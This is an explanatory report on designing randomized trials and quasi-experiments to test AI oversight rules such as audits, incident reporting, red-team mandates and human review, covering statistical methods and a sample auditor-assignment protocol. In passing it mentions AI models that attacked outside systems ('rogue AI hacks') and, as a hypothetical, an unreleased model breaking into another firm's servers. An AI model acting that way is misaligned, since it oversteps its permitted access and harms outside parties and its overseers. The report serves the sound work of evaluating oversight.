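# Using randomized field experiments to test whether AI oversight institutions work

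## AI oversight institutions and what an experiment can show about them

An AI oversight institution is a standing rule or body that checks the developers or users of artificial intelligence systems. Examples include audit regimes, reporting duties, testing mandates, and rules requiring a person to approve a machine's recommendations. Governments and companies have adopted such rules expecting them to make AI safer. Hardly anyone has tested whether they do by comparing those subject to a rule with similar ones who are not, as drug trials compare treated and untreated patients.

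A randomized field experiment, or trial, makes that comparison in a real working setting and assigns the intervention at random. Where researchers cannot randomize, a quasi-experiment uses a date, a threshold or an accident in how a rule took effect to form the comparison group. Researchers have used both methods for years in pollution control, workplace safety, health care and the courts, but they have barely begun to use them in AI oversight.

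### Four institutions and their status in December 2026

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation assesses a company against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for such audits of "frontier" developers, those whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would verify the company's own safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information.

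The main American example is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the title means AI in general. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

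California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. So far, the state has only recommended making third-party oversight mandatory. It published that recommendation on 18 November with *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

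Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The term includes loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), when either leads to death or bodily injury. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Outside researchers who want to test whether the duty works will therefore need the state's help to see the data. California and Illinois have also enacted frontier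 AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A red-team mandate requires people to search deliberately for a system's dangerous failures, usually before release. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of high-risk models share their red-team results, but that order is defunct, according to the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The EU AI Act contains a red-team mandate in Article 55, which since August 2025 has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing.

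California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, takes a looser approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment team under Scott Singer, describes a bargain in which frontier companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Companies can therefore largely choose how to test.

Under a human review requirement, a person must check, approve or be able to overturn an AI system's output. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and also sets duties on accuracy and robustness (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those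 for high-risk systems. Anyone planning a study around the oversight duty needs to check which start date now applies to the sector they are studying.

### From a rule to less harm

All four institutions depend on the same causal chain. A rule has to produce compliance, compliance has to change what people do, and the change has to reduce harm.

| Institution | Compliance | Changed behaviour | Less harm |
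|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | The company hires an auditor and opens its records | Engineers fix what the auditor finds, or fix it early because they expect the visit | Fewer dangerous failures occur |
| Incident reporting | The company reports serious incidents on time | The regulator and other developers learn the cause and act on it | The same failure recurs less often |
| Red-team mandate | Testers attack the system before release | The developer repairs the system or delays it | Fewer attacks and accidents succeed |
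| Human review | A person looks at the output | That person overturns the wrong ones | Fewer people suffer a wrong decision |

Suppose a rule calls for a developer to hire an outside auditor for a coding agent it sells. The rule fails to secure compliance if the developer hires nobody, which carries no legal penalty if the rule is voluntary. It fails to change behaviour if the developer hires an auditor but chooses which documents the auditor reads and ships the same model on the same day. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The rule fails to prevent harm if the engineers fix every flaw in the auditor's report, but an unreleased research version that the audit didn't cover then breaks into another firm's servers.

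A rule can also fail to cover a harmful event. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, one of several recent cases in which AI models themselves attacked outside systems.

A study can measure outcomes at any of the links. The final outcome is the harm that the institution exists to prevent. A surrogate outcome is something easier to measure that stands in for it, such as the number of audits completed or flaws found. Researchers will often have to use surrogates. New York's law, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and no trial can run long enough to observe enough such incidents. But a study that finds more completed audits has tested only the first link, so the case for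 the remaining links depends on argument or other evidence.

### The missing comparison

Testing whether an audit rule works means comparing the same year with and without an audit. Let Y(1) be the number of serious incidents that a company would have in that year with an audit, and Y(0) the number without one. Statisticians call these the company's potential outcomes, and the effect of the audit on that company is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because only one version of the year takes place, and the other, called the counterfactual, does not.

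A study can estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a group of companies. The usual estimate is the difference in means, which is the average number of incidents among audited companies minus the average among unaudited ones. Whether this estimate can be trusted depends on how the companies ended up in each group.

Some invented figures show how far it can go wrong. Take 100 developers. Fifty are careful and would have 4 incidents a year without an audit, and fifty are careless and would have 10. An audit prevents exactly one incident at any of them, so the true average effect is −1. Now let the companies volunteer, and suppose that 40 of the careful ones and 10 of the careless ones do. The audited group averages 4.2 incidents and the unaudited group 8.8. The difference is −4.6, which makes the audit look more than four times as effective as it is. It splits into two parts:

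difference in means = average effect on the audited + (average Y(0) of the audited − average Y(0) of the unaudited)

−4.6 = −1 + (5.2 − 8.8)

The term in brackets, −3.6, is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the two groups even without an auditor. Mukundan and colleagues give a regression formula for the same quantity. Omitting a factor shifts the estimate by that factor's effect on the outcome times its covariance with the treatment, divided by the variance of the treatment. In the example, the effect of carefulness is −6 incidents, its covariance with volunteering is 0.15, and the variance of volunteering is 0.25, so the shift is −6 × 0.15 / 0.25 = −3.6.

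An analyst with a good measure of carefulness could adjust for it, but companies that accept scrutiny early probably differ from the rest in many other ways that nobody has recorded. Random assignment deals with all of these differences at once. If a lottery picks the 50 companies to audit, neither carefulness nor any other trait, known or unknown, is systematically related to being audited. The expected averages are then 6 incidents with an audit and 7 without, and the difference is the true effect of −1.

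This holds on average over many possible draws. With only a handful of companies, a single draw will often be lopsided, which is a serious problem for testing a commitment that six companies signed. The calculation also assumes that auditing one company does not affect incidents at the others. But it can affect them if the unaudited companies copy the repairs or hire away the auditor's staff. Researchers call this interference, and when it happens, the simple difference in means no longer gives the effect of the rule.

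Comparing the same companies before and after a rule reduces the selection problem, because each company is compared with itself, but it introduces another bias by mixing the rule's effect with everything else that changed over the same period. Suppose that more capable models add 3 incidents at every developer between the first year and the second, and that randomly chosen audited companies go from an average of 7 incidents to 9. A before-and-after comparison would attribute two extra incidents to the audit, when it actually prevented one. The error is visible only by comparison with the unaudited companies, which went from 7 to 10. AI changes from month to month, so the background trend can easily be larger than the effect of any rule.

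*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomized trial at Colorado's labour department of a generative AI tool that helps staff with fact-finding in benefit claims. The tool did better than historical baselines, and the staff who used it liked it. But the researchers found no time savings relative to the control group, and saving time was the benefit they had set out to test. Without the control group, the department could well have bought the tool based on its past figures and its staff's opinions.

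### Models, people and rules

Writers on AI policy use "evaluation" to mean studying how a model behaves, how access to AI affects people, or how an oversight rule affects developers or users. These questions need different evidence, and this report covers only the third.

Benchmarks, which score a model on fixed tasks, and red-team exercises provide evidence about how a model behaves. In one pilot that Ho and colleagues describe, the US standards agency NIST had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers try out seven AI applications, while experts annotated the results. The experts recorded more risk than the red teamers had perceived for one application, and less than the field testers had perceived for another. These results are useful for understanding how to measure applications, but they do not show whether a developer who must undergo such testing releases a safer product.

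Randomized trials already test how access to AI affects people, and these are the studies most easily confused with trials of oversight institutions, because the method is the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that assign human participants to have AI access or not and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. The Colorado trial fits that description, and so do trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. Such a trial might show that a model gives novices real help, but it would not show whether a red-team mandate would have led the developer to block that help before release.

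In an experiment on an oversight rule, the treatment is the rule itself. The researcher assigns units to treatment or comparison, and the unit of assignment may be a company, a product, a team, an auditor, a case or a period of time. The outcomes are what developers and users then do, and what harm follows.

Ho and colleagues come close to this question when they compare evaluation methods. They sort the methods by when they are used, the period they cover, how broadly they assess, and whether they can establish a causal effect. They give benchmarking, red-teaming, impact assessment and auditing a "No" on causal effect. As the example of the invented developers illustrates, causal inference requires a control group, and these methods have none as organisations now practise them. An audit can confirm that a hospital's decision-support tool functions as intended, and a benchmark can show that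 it picks out the right patients. Neither can establish whether patients recover better than they would have without the tool, because that also depends on how doctors respond to its advice and how it fits into their work.

When the comparison adds methods from public law, only "pilot testing and RCTs" (randomized controlled trials) are marked "Yes". Quality assurance and performance measurement are not, though according to the article, quality assurance could support causal claims if staff randomly withheld some cases from the AI tool. Grouping pilots with trials is generous, because many pilots have no comparison group and so have the same weakness as any before-and-after study.

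The "No" beside auditing is a judgement about research design, specifically about what an audit can establish about the effects of an AI system. The comparison does not cover whether audits make companies or hospitals behave more safely. A researcher can study that by making the audit the treatment in an experiment, sending auditors to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals that use the same tool, and counting the patients who come to harm in both halves.

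## Designing a trial of an oversight rule

Researchers who send auditors to a random half of a group of hospitals must also decide what the other hospitals receive, who counts the harmed patients, how to tell a real effect from chance, and which of these decisions to publish before they see any data.

### What to assign and what to compare it with

*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) proposes randomly assigning individuals, firms or whole jurisdictions to different legal rules. For AI rules, the obvious unit is the company, since most of these rules bind companies, but there are very few frontier developers. Smaller units such as products or teams are more numerous, but they are also more closely connected, so a rule applied to one can more easily affect the others.

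The comparison group determines what a trial tests. Comparing audited companies with unaudited ones tests whether audits work. Comparing auditors assigned at random with auditors the companies pick themselves tests whether it matters how auditors are chosen. Once all six signatories of the White House accord have hired an auditor, none of them can serve in an unaudited group. Researchers could still vary how much access the auditors get, or randomize the order in which the audits begin.

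*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers who mainly want to measure an intervention can ethically delay it for some units only if there is real doubt about its benefit. If a phased rollout is inevitable, randomizing the order in which units start gives better evidence than most non-randomized evaluations.

### An outcome the company does not control

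Someone outside the company has to measure the outcome, in the same way in both arms, because an audit can change how many incidents are reported as well as how many occur. Suppose an audit cuts a developer's true incidents from 7 a year to 6 and also gets its staff to report 90% of them instead of 50%. The reported count rises from 3.5 to 5.4, so in a trial that relied on company reports, audits would appear to cause incidents. If the outcome is an auditor's own findings, the trial also needs a backcheck (an independent second measurement) in both arms.

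For AI products that keep logs, human graders can supply this measurement without reading everything. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a method in which software predicts a grade for every logged episode and people grade a random sample. The estimated failure rate is the average, over all episodes, of

predicted grade + (R / φ) × (human grade − predicted grade)

where R is 1 if a person graded the episode and 0 otherwise, and φ is the probability, fixed beforehand, that a person would grade it. If the software predicts failures in 2% of 10,000 conversations, and a random 500 show that people find on average one percentage point more, the estimate is 3%. The estimate is unbiased even when the prediction model is wrong, because the evaluator controls the draw. The company must not be able to choose or edit the logs.

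Graders who know which arm an episode came from may favour one arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stripping identifying data from the outputs, shuffling them, and using graders who have no other role in the study. It also recommends setting a minimum level of agreement between graders.

### Six companies

With few units, the safest analysis is a permutation test, which relies only on the randomness of the lottery. Suppose three audited companies have 4, 5 and 6 incidents and three unaudited ones have 8, 9 and 11. If the audit had no effect on any company, each would have had the same number of incidents whichever three the lottery picked. The analyst can therefore calculate the difference in means for every possible draw and count how many draws give a difference at least as extreme as the one observed.

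There are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways to pick three companies from six. The actual assignment gives the largest possible difference in favour of audits, and swapping the two groups gives the largest possible difference against them. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. Every audited company did better than every unaudited one, so no other result could have given a lower p-value, but 0.10 is still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

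| Companies, split evenly | Possible draws | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |
| 12 | 924 | 2/924 = 0.002 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. An evenly split trial needs at least twelve companies to reach that threshold with a two-sided test. A one-sided test could reach 0.05 with six companies, but it could not detect an audit rule that makes things worse.

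Pairing similar companies before randomizing makes the arms more alike, but it raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. The test in *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) swaps treatment only within pairs, so G pairs allow 2^G assignments. Three pairs allow 8 assignments, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes six pairs. The protocol of a Ugandan school trial, *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, gives the same minimum of six matched pairs, or four unmatched clusters per arm.

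A small p-value from this test is evidence against the sharp null, the claim that the rule affected no company at all. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) points out that the test can reject this claim too often to be used as a test of whether the average effect is zero. For example, an audit that helped some developers and hurt others equally could lead to a rejection even though its average effect was zero.

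### Randomizing the order of starts

A trial of six companies can yield more information if all of them are eventually audited and a lottery decides when each one starts. This is called a staggered-start, or stepped-wedge, design. *Impact of a transition nurse program*, a protocol for a trial aimed at reducing hospital readmissions among elderly patients, uses this design. Nobody receives the programme for the first two months, and then one of six clusters starts every two months until all have it.

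Six companies can start in 6! = 720 different orders. If the researchers measure incidents in every period, each order gives a different set of comparisons, and the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.10 to 1/720, or about 0.0014. It is twice that if another order gives an equally extreme result in the opposite direction.

That improves resolution, but the trial still has only six companies, not 720. In *Robust analysis of stepped wedge trials using cluster‐level summaries within periods*, Thompson, Davey and colleagues (2018) simulated trials of an intervention that raised the odds of the outcome by 30%. With nine clusters, their permutation method had a statistical power of only 10% to 27%, so it would have missed the effect at least 73% of the time. Such small trials are nonetheless common. IMPACT Collaboratory's *IMPACT authors provide insights into methodology* (2024) describes a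 review of 61 staggered trials with two to six clusters. Few of the trial reports explained the small number of clusters or discussed it as a limitation.

The design also depends on whether the analyst compares companies only within the same period or also compares each company with its own past. In any period, some companies have started following the rule and others have not, but all face the same models and attackers, so comparing them cancels any trend they share. Comparing a company with its own past adds precision but requires the analyst to model the trend. Thompson and colleagues found that the standard regression model did this badly when trends differed between clusters. Where clusters also differed strongly from one another, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 60% to 77% of simulations. Intervals from the permutation method, which compares only within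 periods, contained it in 94% to 96%.

Carry-over is the other difficulty. An audit can't be undone, so the design never switches a company back, but the effect may grow or fade after the start. Suppose that an audit prevents one incident in its first period and three in its second. Company A starts in period 1 and company B in period 2. Between those periods, the number of incidents prevented rises by one at B and by two at A. An analyst who uses A as the benchmark for B will conclude that B's audit added an incident. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, warn that this kind of error can reverse the sign of the overall estimate. It can happen when the analyst assumes a constant effect, or lets the effect vary with the calendar date when it depends on time since the start. They don't cover effects that vary with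 both. The effects of AI audits probably would, because auditors learn while the models they examine keep changing.

*Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) assumes that nobody reacts before their start date, but a developer who knows that the auditor is coming in May might start repairs in March. Early repairs make the waiting companies look safer and the audit look less useful. Drawing each company's name shortly before its turn reduces this problem, but it also removes some of the deterrent effect that a regulator may be relying on.

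When the timing of a rollout is random, data from before the start can add a lot of precision. The usual before-and-after comparison of two groups gives each unit's earlier outcomes a weight of one, but Roth and Sant'Anna estimate that weight instead. They applied their method to the randomized rollout of a police training programme in Chicago. The original study had reported large falls in complaints, but a statistical error had inflated its estimates. The corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints and could rule out only reductions larger than 33%. With the new weights, the same data ruled out reductions larger than 13%.

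### Assigning products, teams, auditors, cases or weeks

A trial can also work around the shortage of companies by randomizing smaller units within them, but the comparison can fail in a different way for each type of unit.

| Unit | What the lottery decides | How the comparison can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which of a developer's products get an audit | Engineers copy the repairs to the other products |
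| Team | Which research teams must explain their work to a reviewer | Teams share code and managers |
| Auditor | Which auditor visits which company | Auditors go easy on companies that may hire them later |
| Case | Which AI recommendations a person must check | The reviewer carries habits from one case to the next |
| Week | When a checking rule applies | Effects last into the following week |

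Some of this randomization would take very little extra work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether a company's staff understand the research that AI does for them, with some audits selected at random or by stratified sampling across organisational units. The stated purpose is to track trends, but if auditors drew whole teams at random, the remaining teams would form a comparison group.

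Cases are the most plentiful unit to randomize, but they can also be the most misleading. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. The usual analysis treats the cases as independent, but the same person decided all of them. In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half the cases will find no effect, even though showing it in every case would change decisions. The same point applies to a rule that requires a person to check only some AI outputs. A better design first randomizes the share of cases each reviewer must check, then randomizes which cases those are.

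When the lottery assigns whole companies or reviewers, the cases within each one resemble each other and carry less information than their number suggests. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so a trial that assigns clusters needs about 11 times as many cases as one that assigns cases individually. In such a trial, 200 cases from one company provide about as much information as 18 independent cases.

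Collecting more cases per company hardly helps, because the effective number of cases per company can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Six companies with a million cases each would give no more information than 120 independent cases. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes a breastfeeding trial with this problem. It had 40 midwifery teams, 20 per arm, and aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. Assigning mothers individually would require about 385 per arm for 80% power. In similar trials, ρ ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. At 0.005, about 22 mothers per team would be enough, but at 0.07 the trial would need at least 27 teams per arm, however many mothers each team saw.

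### Interference between developers

AI developers hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and compete for the same customers, so a trial that audits only some of them can be biased in either direction. If unaudited developers copy the repairs that audited developers make, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the audit's effect. The trial can also overestimate the effect if customers who want fewer safeguards leave audited developers for unaudited ones, because this widens the difference between the groups.

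In the second case, suppose every developer would have 7 incidents without the rule. Auditing half of them moves one incident from each audited developer to an unaudited one, so the average becomes 6 for audited developers and 8 for unaudited ones. The estimated effect is −2, although the total number of incidents has not changed. If the regulator then audits everyone, customers have no unaudited developer to move to, and the average returns to 7.

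The American securities regulator, the SEC, ran a trial with this problem. From 2005 to 2007 it suspended a restriction on short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall, for about a third of the stocks in a large index. According to Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential pilot problems*, short sellers became more aggressive in those stocks and less aggressive in the others, apparently because they moved from the restricted stocks to the unrestricted ones. The difference between the groups therefore overstated the effect of the suspension. When the SEC lifted the restriction for all stocks in 2007, short selling became more aggressive even in stocks that had been free of it for two years, so comparing the two groups then understated the effect.

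Researchers can limit spillovers by assigning whole groups that have little contact with one another, as researchers in Kenya did when they assigned entire local markets to clinic inspections. If the treated share also varies from group to group, they can estimate the spillover separately from the direct effect of treatment by comparing untreated units in heavily treated groups with those in lightly treated ones. They still have to assume something about who affects whom. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* gives the example of a study that allows for effects on geographic neighbours but misses effects between friends online.

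This remedy is mostly unavailable for rules on frontier developers. Boehmer and colleagues note that financial regulators usually have only one market to work with, and regulators of companies that sell the same models worldwide are in much the same position. The remedy suits rules for users of AI far better, since hospitals or benefit offices in different regions share few staff and no customers.

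### Assigning a rule and complying with it

If a regulator cannot or will not force a random half of companies to accept an audit, researchers can instead randomize an encouragement, such as a free audit or help with the paperwork, and let each company decide. Some companies will decline the offer, and some that receive no offer will hire an auditor anyway.

Go back to developers who average 7 incidents without an audit and 6 with one. If 60% of those with the offer take an audit and 20% of the rest arrange their own, the two groups average 6.4 and 6.8. The effect of being assigned the offer is −0.4. Dividing it by the difference in take-up gives the effect of complying:

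(6.4 − 6.8) / (0.6 − 0.2) = −1

This division is valid only if the offer affects incidents solely by causing companies to take an audit, and if it discourages no company from having one. The first condition would fail if the letter frightened engineers into fixing problems on their own. The result also applies only to companies whose decision depended on the offer. That excludes careless developers who refuse a free audit, who may be the ones a mandatory rule most needs to reach.

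Randomizing encouragement requires a larger sample than randomizing compliance itself. If encouragement raises take-up by 40 percentage points, the effect of assignment is 0.4 times the effect of complying, so the trial needs about six times as many companies (1/0.4²). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect among compliers as a check. That order suits oversight rules because regulators can't guarantee compliance with the rules they impose.

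### Registering the plan

The SEC's trial also shows the risk of letting researchers choose which outcomes to study after the experiment. Early studies found that lifting the restriction had no effect on share prices or on the number of shares sold short. But more than 60 later papers attributed indirect effects to it, on outcomes from research spending to workplace safety. In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black, Desai and colleagues (2024) re-examined the main findings of four prominent papers, using a sample that closely matched the real experiment, and found minimal support for them. Some papers had explained the effects by proposing that managers feared attacks by short sellers, but Black and colleagues found no sign of opposition from managers in the business press or in letters to the SEC.

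A random draw does not protect against this kind of search. A researcher who tests sixty outcomes that the rule never touched should expect about three to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Researchers can also choose among analyses that give different results. Thompson and colleagues reanalysed a trial of a tuberculosis test in 14 Brazilian laboratories and got a p-value of 0.02 from comparisons within periods and 0.10 from the standard regression.

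Researchers should therefore publish one primary outcome, the sample and exclusions, the exact analysis, and the smallest effect that would matter to the regulator before the lottery. Given the SEC case, they should also publish the causal channel they expect, with a prediction for each step. If an audit is supposed to work by getting engineers to fix flaws, researchers should specify how they will count the fixes. They can also predict what will happen after the experiment ends. Once the SEC had exempted all stocks from the rule, any gap the experiment had caused should have closed, but few of the later papers include this check.

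### A protocol for assigning auditors to products

Suppose a regulator already requires a yearly third-party audit of AI agents that handle customers' accounts, such as by issuing refunds or changing bookings. Vendors choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a trial could test one way to do that. The design below borrows its central idea from a trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The vendors, failure rates and correlations are invented.

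| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Units | 160 products from 160 vendors, 80 per arm |
| Lottery | The trial office randomizes within groups of products that run on the same underlying model |
| Treatment arm | The office draws an auditor from an accredited pool and pays it from a common fund |
| Comparison arm | The vendor picks an auditor from the same pool and pays it directly |
| Same in both arms | Audit standard, fee, number of days and access to records |
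| Primary outcome | Share of live conversations with a serious failure, seven to nine months after the lottery |
| Measurement | Blinded graders read 200 conversations per product, which the office draws at random from complete logs |
| Secondary outcome | Flaws that the auditor missed, from a backcheck of 20 products in each arm |

A serious failure means the agent changed an account without permission, revealed another person's data, or gave false information that cost the customer money. Before the lottery, the trial office grades a first sample from every product to set a baseline and estimate ρ.

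For the sample size, take a failure rate of 6% in the comparison arm and a smallest effect of interest that halves it to 3%. For 80% power at the 0.005 threshold, the number of independent conversations needed per arm is

(2.81 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,265

Multiplying by the design effect of 10.95 gives about 13,850 conversations per arm, or 70 products at 200 conversations each. The other ten products per arm allow for vendors' withdrawals. Reading 400 conversations per product would double the graders' work and save only three products per arm. If the baseline shows a ρ of 0.10, each arm needs 133 products, and the office should recruit more vendors or postpone the lottery.

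In the primary analysis, the analyst calculates one failure rate per product and compares the two arms' averages within each underlying-model group, adjusting for the baseline rate. The analyst then simulates the lottery 100,000 times, with the same grouping, to obtain the p-value. Every product stays in its assigned arm, even if its vendor refuses the assigned auditor, and the analyst estimates the effect among compliers as a secondary result. A strict auditor may lead a vendor to withdraw a bad product, which would remove it from the data because the treatment worked. The plan therefore includes a second analysis that counts withdrawn products as having no failures after withdrawal.

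Some interference between the arms will remain. When a developer fixes a flaw in its model, products that use the model improve in both arms, which hides part of the effect. Auditors who work in both arms may also stay lenient towards a vendor who could hire them next year, so the office bars them for two years from paid work for any vendor they were randomly assigned.

The treatment changes both who picks the auditor and who pays, and separating the two effects would take four arms. Both arms have audits, so the trial cannot show whether auditing beats no auditing. It is also far too small to detect an effect on catastrophic failures. If the true effect is zero and 70 products per arm remain, the 95% confidence interval will extend about 1.8 percentage points either side of the estimate, not counting any precision gained from the baseline adjustment. An estimate near zero would rule out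 the halving the regulator hoped for, but not a reduction of a quarter.

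## Learning from rules that were not assigned at random

Most AI rules are not assigned at random. Legislators choose a start date or a size threshold, and researchers later have to find a comparison group among those the rule did not cover. They mostly use difference-in-differences, synthetic control or regression discontinuity. In place of random assignment, each method relies on an assumption about what would have happened without the rule. Researchers can run checks that may show the assumption is false, but they cannot prove that it is true.

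### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences takes the change in a group that comes under a rule and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that does not:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose one state starts requiring doctors to check AI diagnoses. Serious errors in its hospitals rise from 8 to 10 per 10,000 patients, while those in a neighbouring state without the rule rise from 5 to 8. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two increases, 2 − 3 = −1, or one fewer serious error per 10,000 patients. The first state had more errors to begin with, but the subtraction removes any fixed gap between the states. The result estimates the average effect on the hospitals that came under the rule, and it may not hold for hospitals elsewhere.

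The method assumes parallel trends: without the rule, errors in both states would have risen by the same amount. Researchers check whether errors in the two states followed similar trends before the rule, and whether the method shows a false effect on outcomes the rule could not have affected. Passing both checks makes the assumption more plausible, but the trends could still diverge for some other reason in the month the rule begins.

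The assumption is easiest to believe when both groups are in the same organisation. In 2005 the health department for Seattle and King County revised its food code and gave restaurant inspectors a checklist for "critical" violations, leaving them to remember the others. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) took 15 violations whose wording had not changed and compared how citations changed for those on and off the checklist. Their data covered 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors from 2001 to 2009, which let them compare the same inspectors visiting the same restaurants. The checklist had no appreciable effect, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a moderate one. Making a violation more salient had a pronounced effect.

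The inspectors received no extra training on the 15 items and did not know that anyone would study them, so neither training nor awareness of a study could have distorted the result. The evidence is limited because the code revision treated only 15 types of violation, however many inspections took place, and because the outcome measured was citations, not food poisoning.

The finding may not apply to AI auditors. These inspectors had each made about 2,600 visits and hardly needed reminding of the code, but an auditor examining a new model might need reminding. The study's design applies better. If a standards body changes the format of only some items in an audit standard, researchers can compare how often auditors report flaws under the changed and unchanged items.

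### A missing number in a study of public audits

*Gender Shades*, an early audit of commercial face-analysis software, publicly reported that software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made far more errors on some groups than on others. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' products on the same photographs in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group, had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

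A difference-in-differences comparison needs four numbers, and this study has only three, because nobody measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit. Their average error rate in 2018 was about 27%. If it was also 27% at the time of the first audit, the whole improvement at the named companies could be due to the audit. If it was 45%, Amazon and Kairos improved by 18 points without being named, about as much as the least improved of the three named companies.

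There are also only ten ways to choose three companies from five, so even random assignment could not have produced a p-value below 0.10. All three targets responded quickly, so publicity plausibly mattered. The study can't establish how much it mattered, or whether the products improved as much on faces outside the test set. Anyone planning a public audit today can easily avoid the first problem by secretly testing some companies at the start and leaving them unnamed.

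### State laws and postponed European duties

American states are adopting frontier AI laws at different times, with New York's taking effect a year after California's. Researchers have used this kind of staggered adoption to study laws that make companies disclose data breaches, but the method works poorly for laws on frontier developers. A developer that changes its release process to satisfy California changes it for customers in Texas too, so Texas can't serve as an untreated comparison group.

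State rules for users of AI are more promising, because a hospital or court belongs to one state. For instance, researchers have studied Kentucky's bail decisions before and after judges had to start considering a risk score. When states adopt a rule at different times, the analyst should compare each new adopter only with states that do not yet have the rule, because earlier adopters are a misleading benchmark, as they are in a stepped-wedge trial.

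The European Union created another opportunity when it postponed part of its AI Act. The European Parliament adopted the change in June 2026, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that it mostly gave Brussels more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. For eight months, the duties will apply only to the first group. Researchers who start measuring errors in both groups now will have the "before" figures that Raji and Buolamwini lacked.

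Researchers can use the abandoned August 2026 deadline as a check. No high-risk duty began on that date, so if a gap opened between the groups around then, it would reflect either different trends or early preparation by companies. Early preparation is likely, since the postponement came less than two months before the deadline. It would make the later estimate too small, because some companies would already be complying in the "before" period. Researchers should leave chatbots out of this check, because the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August (Clancy 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

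### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

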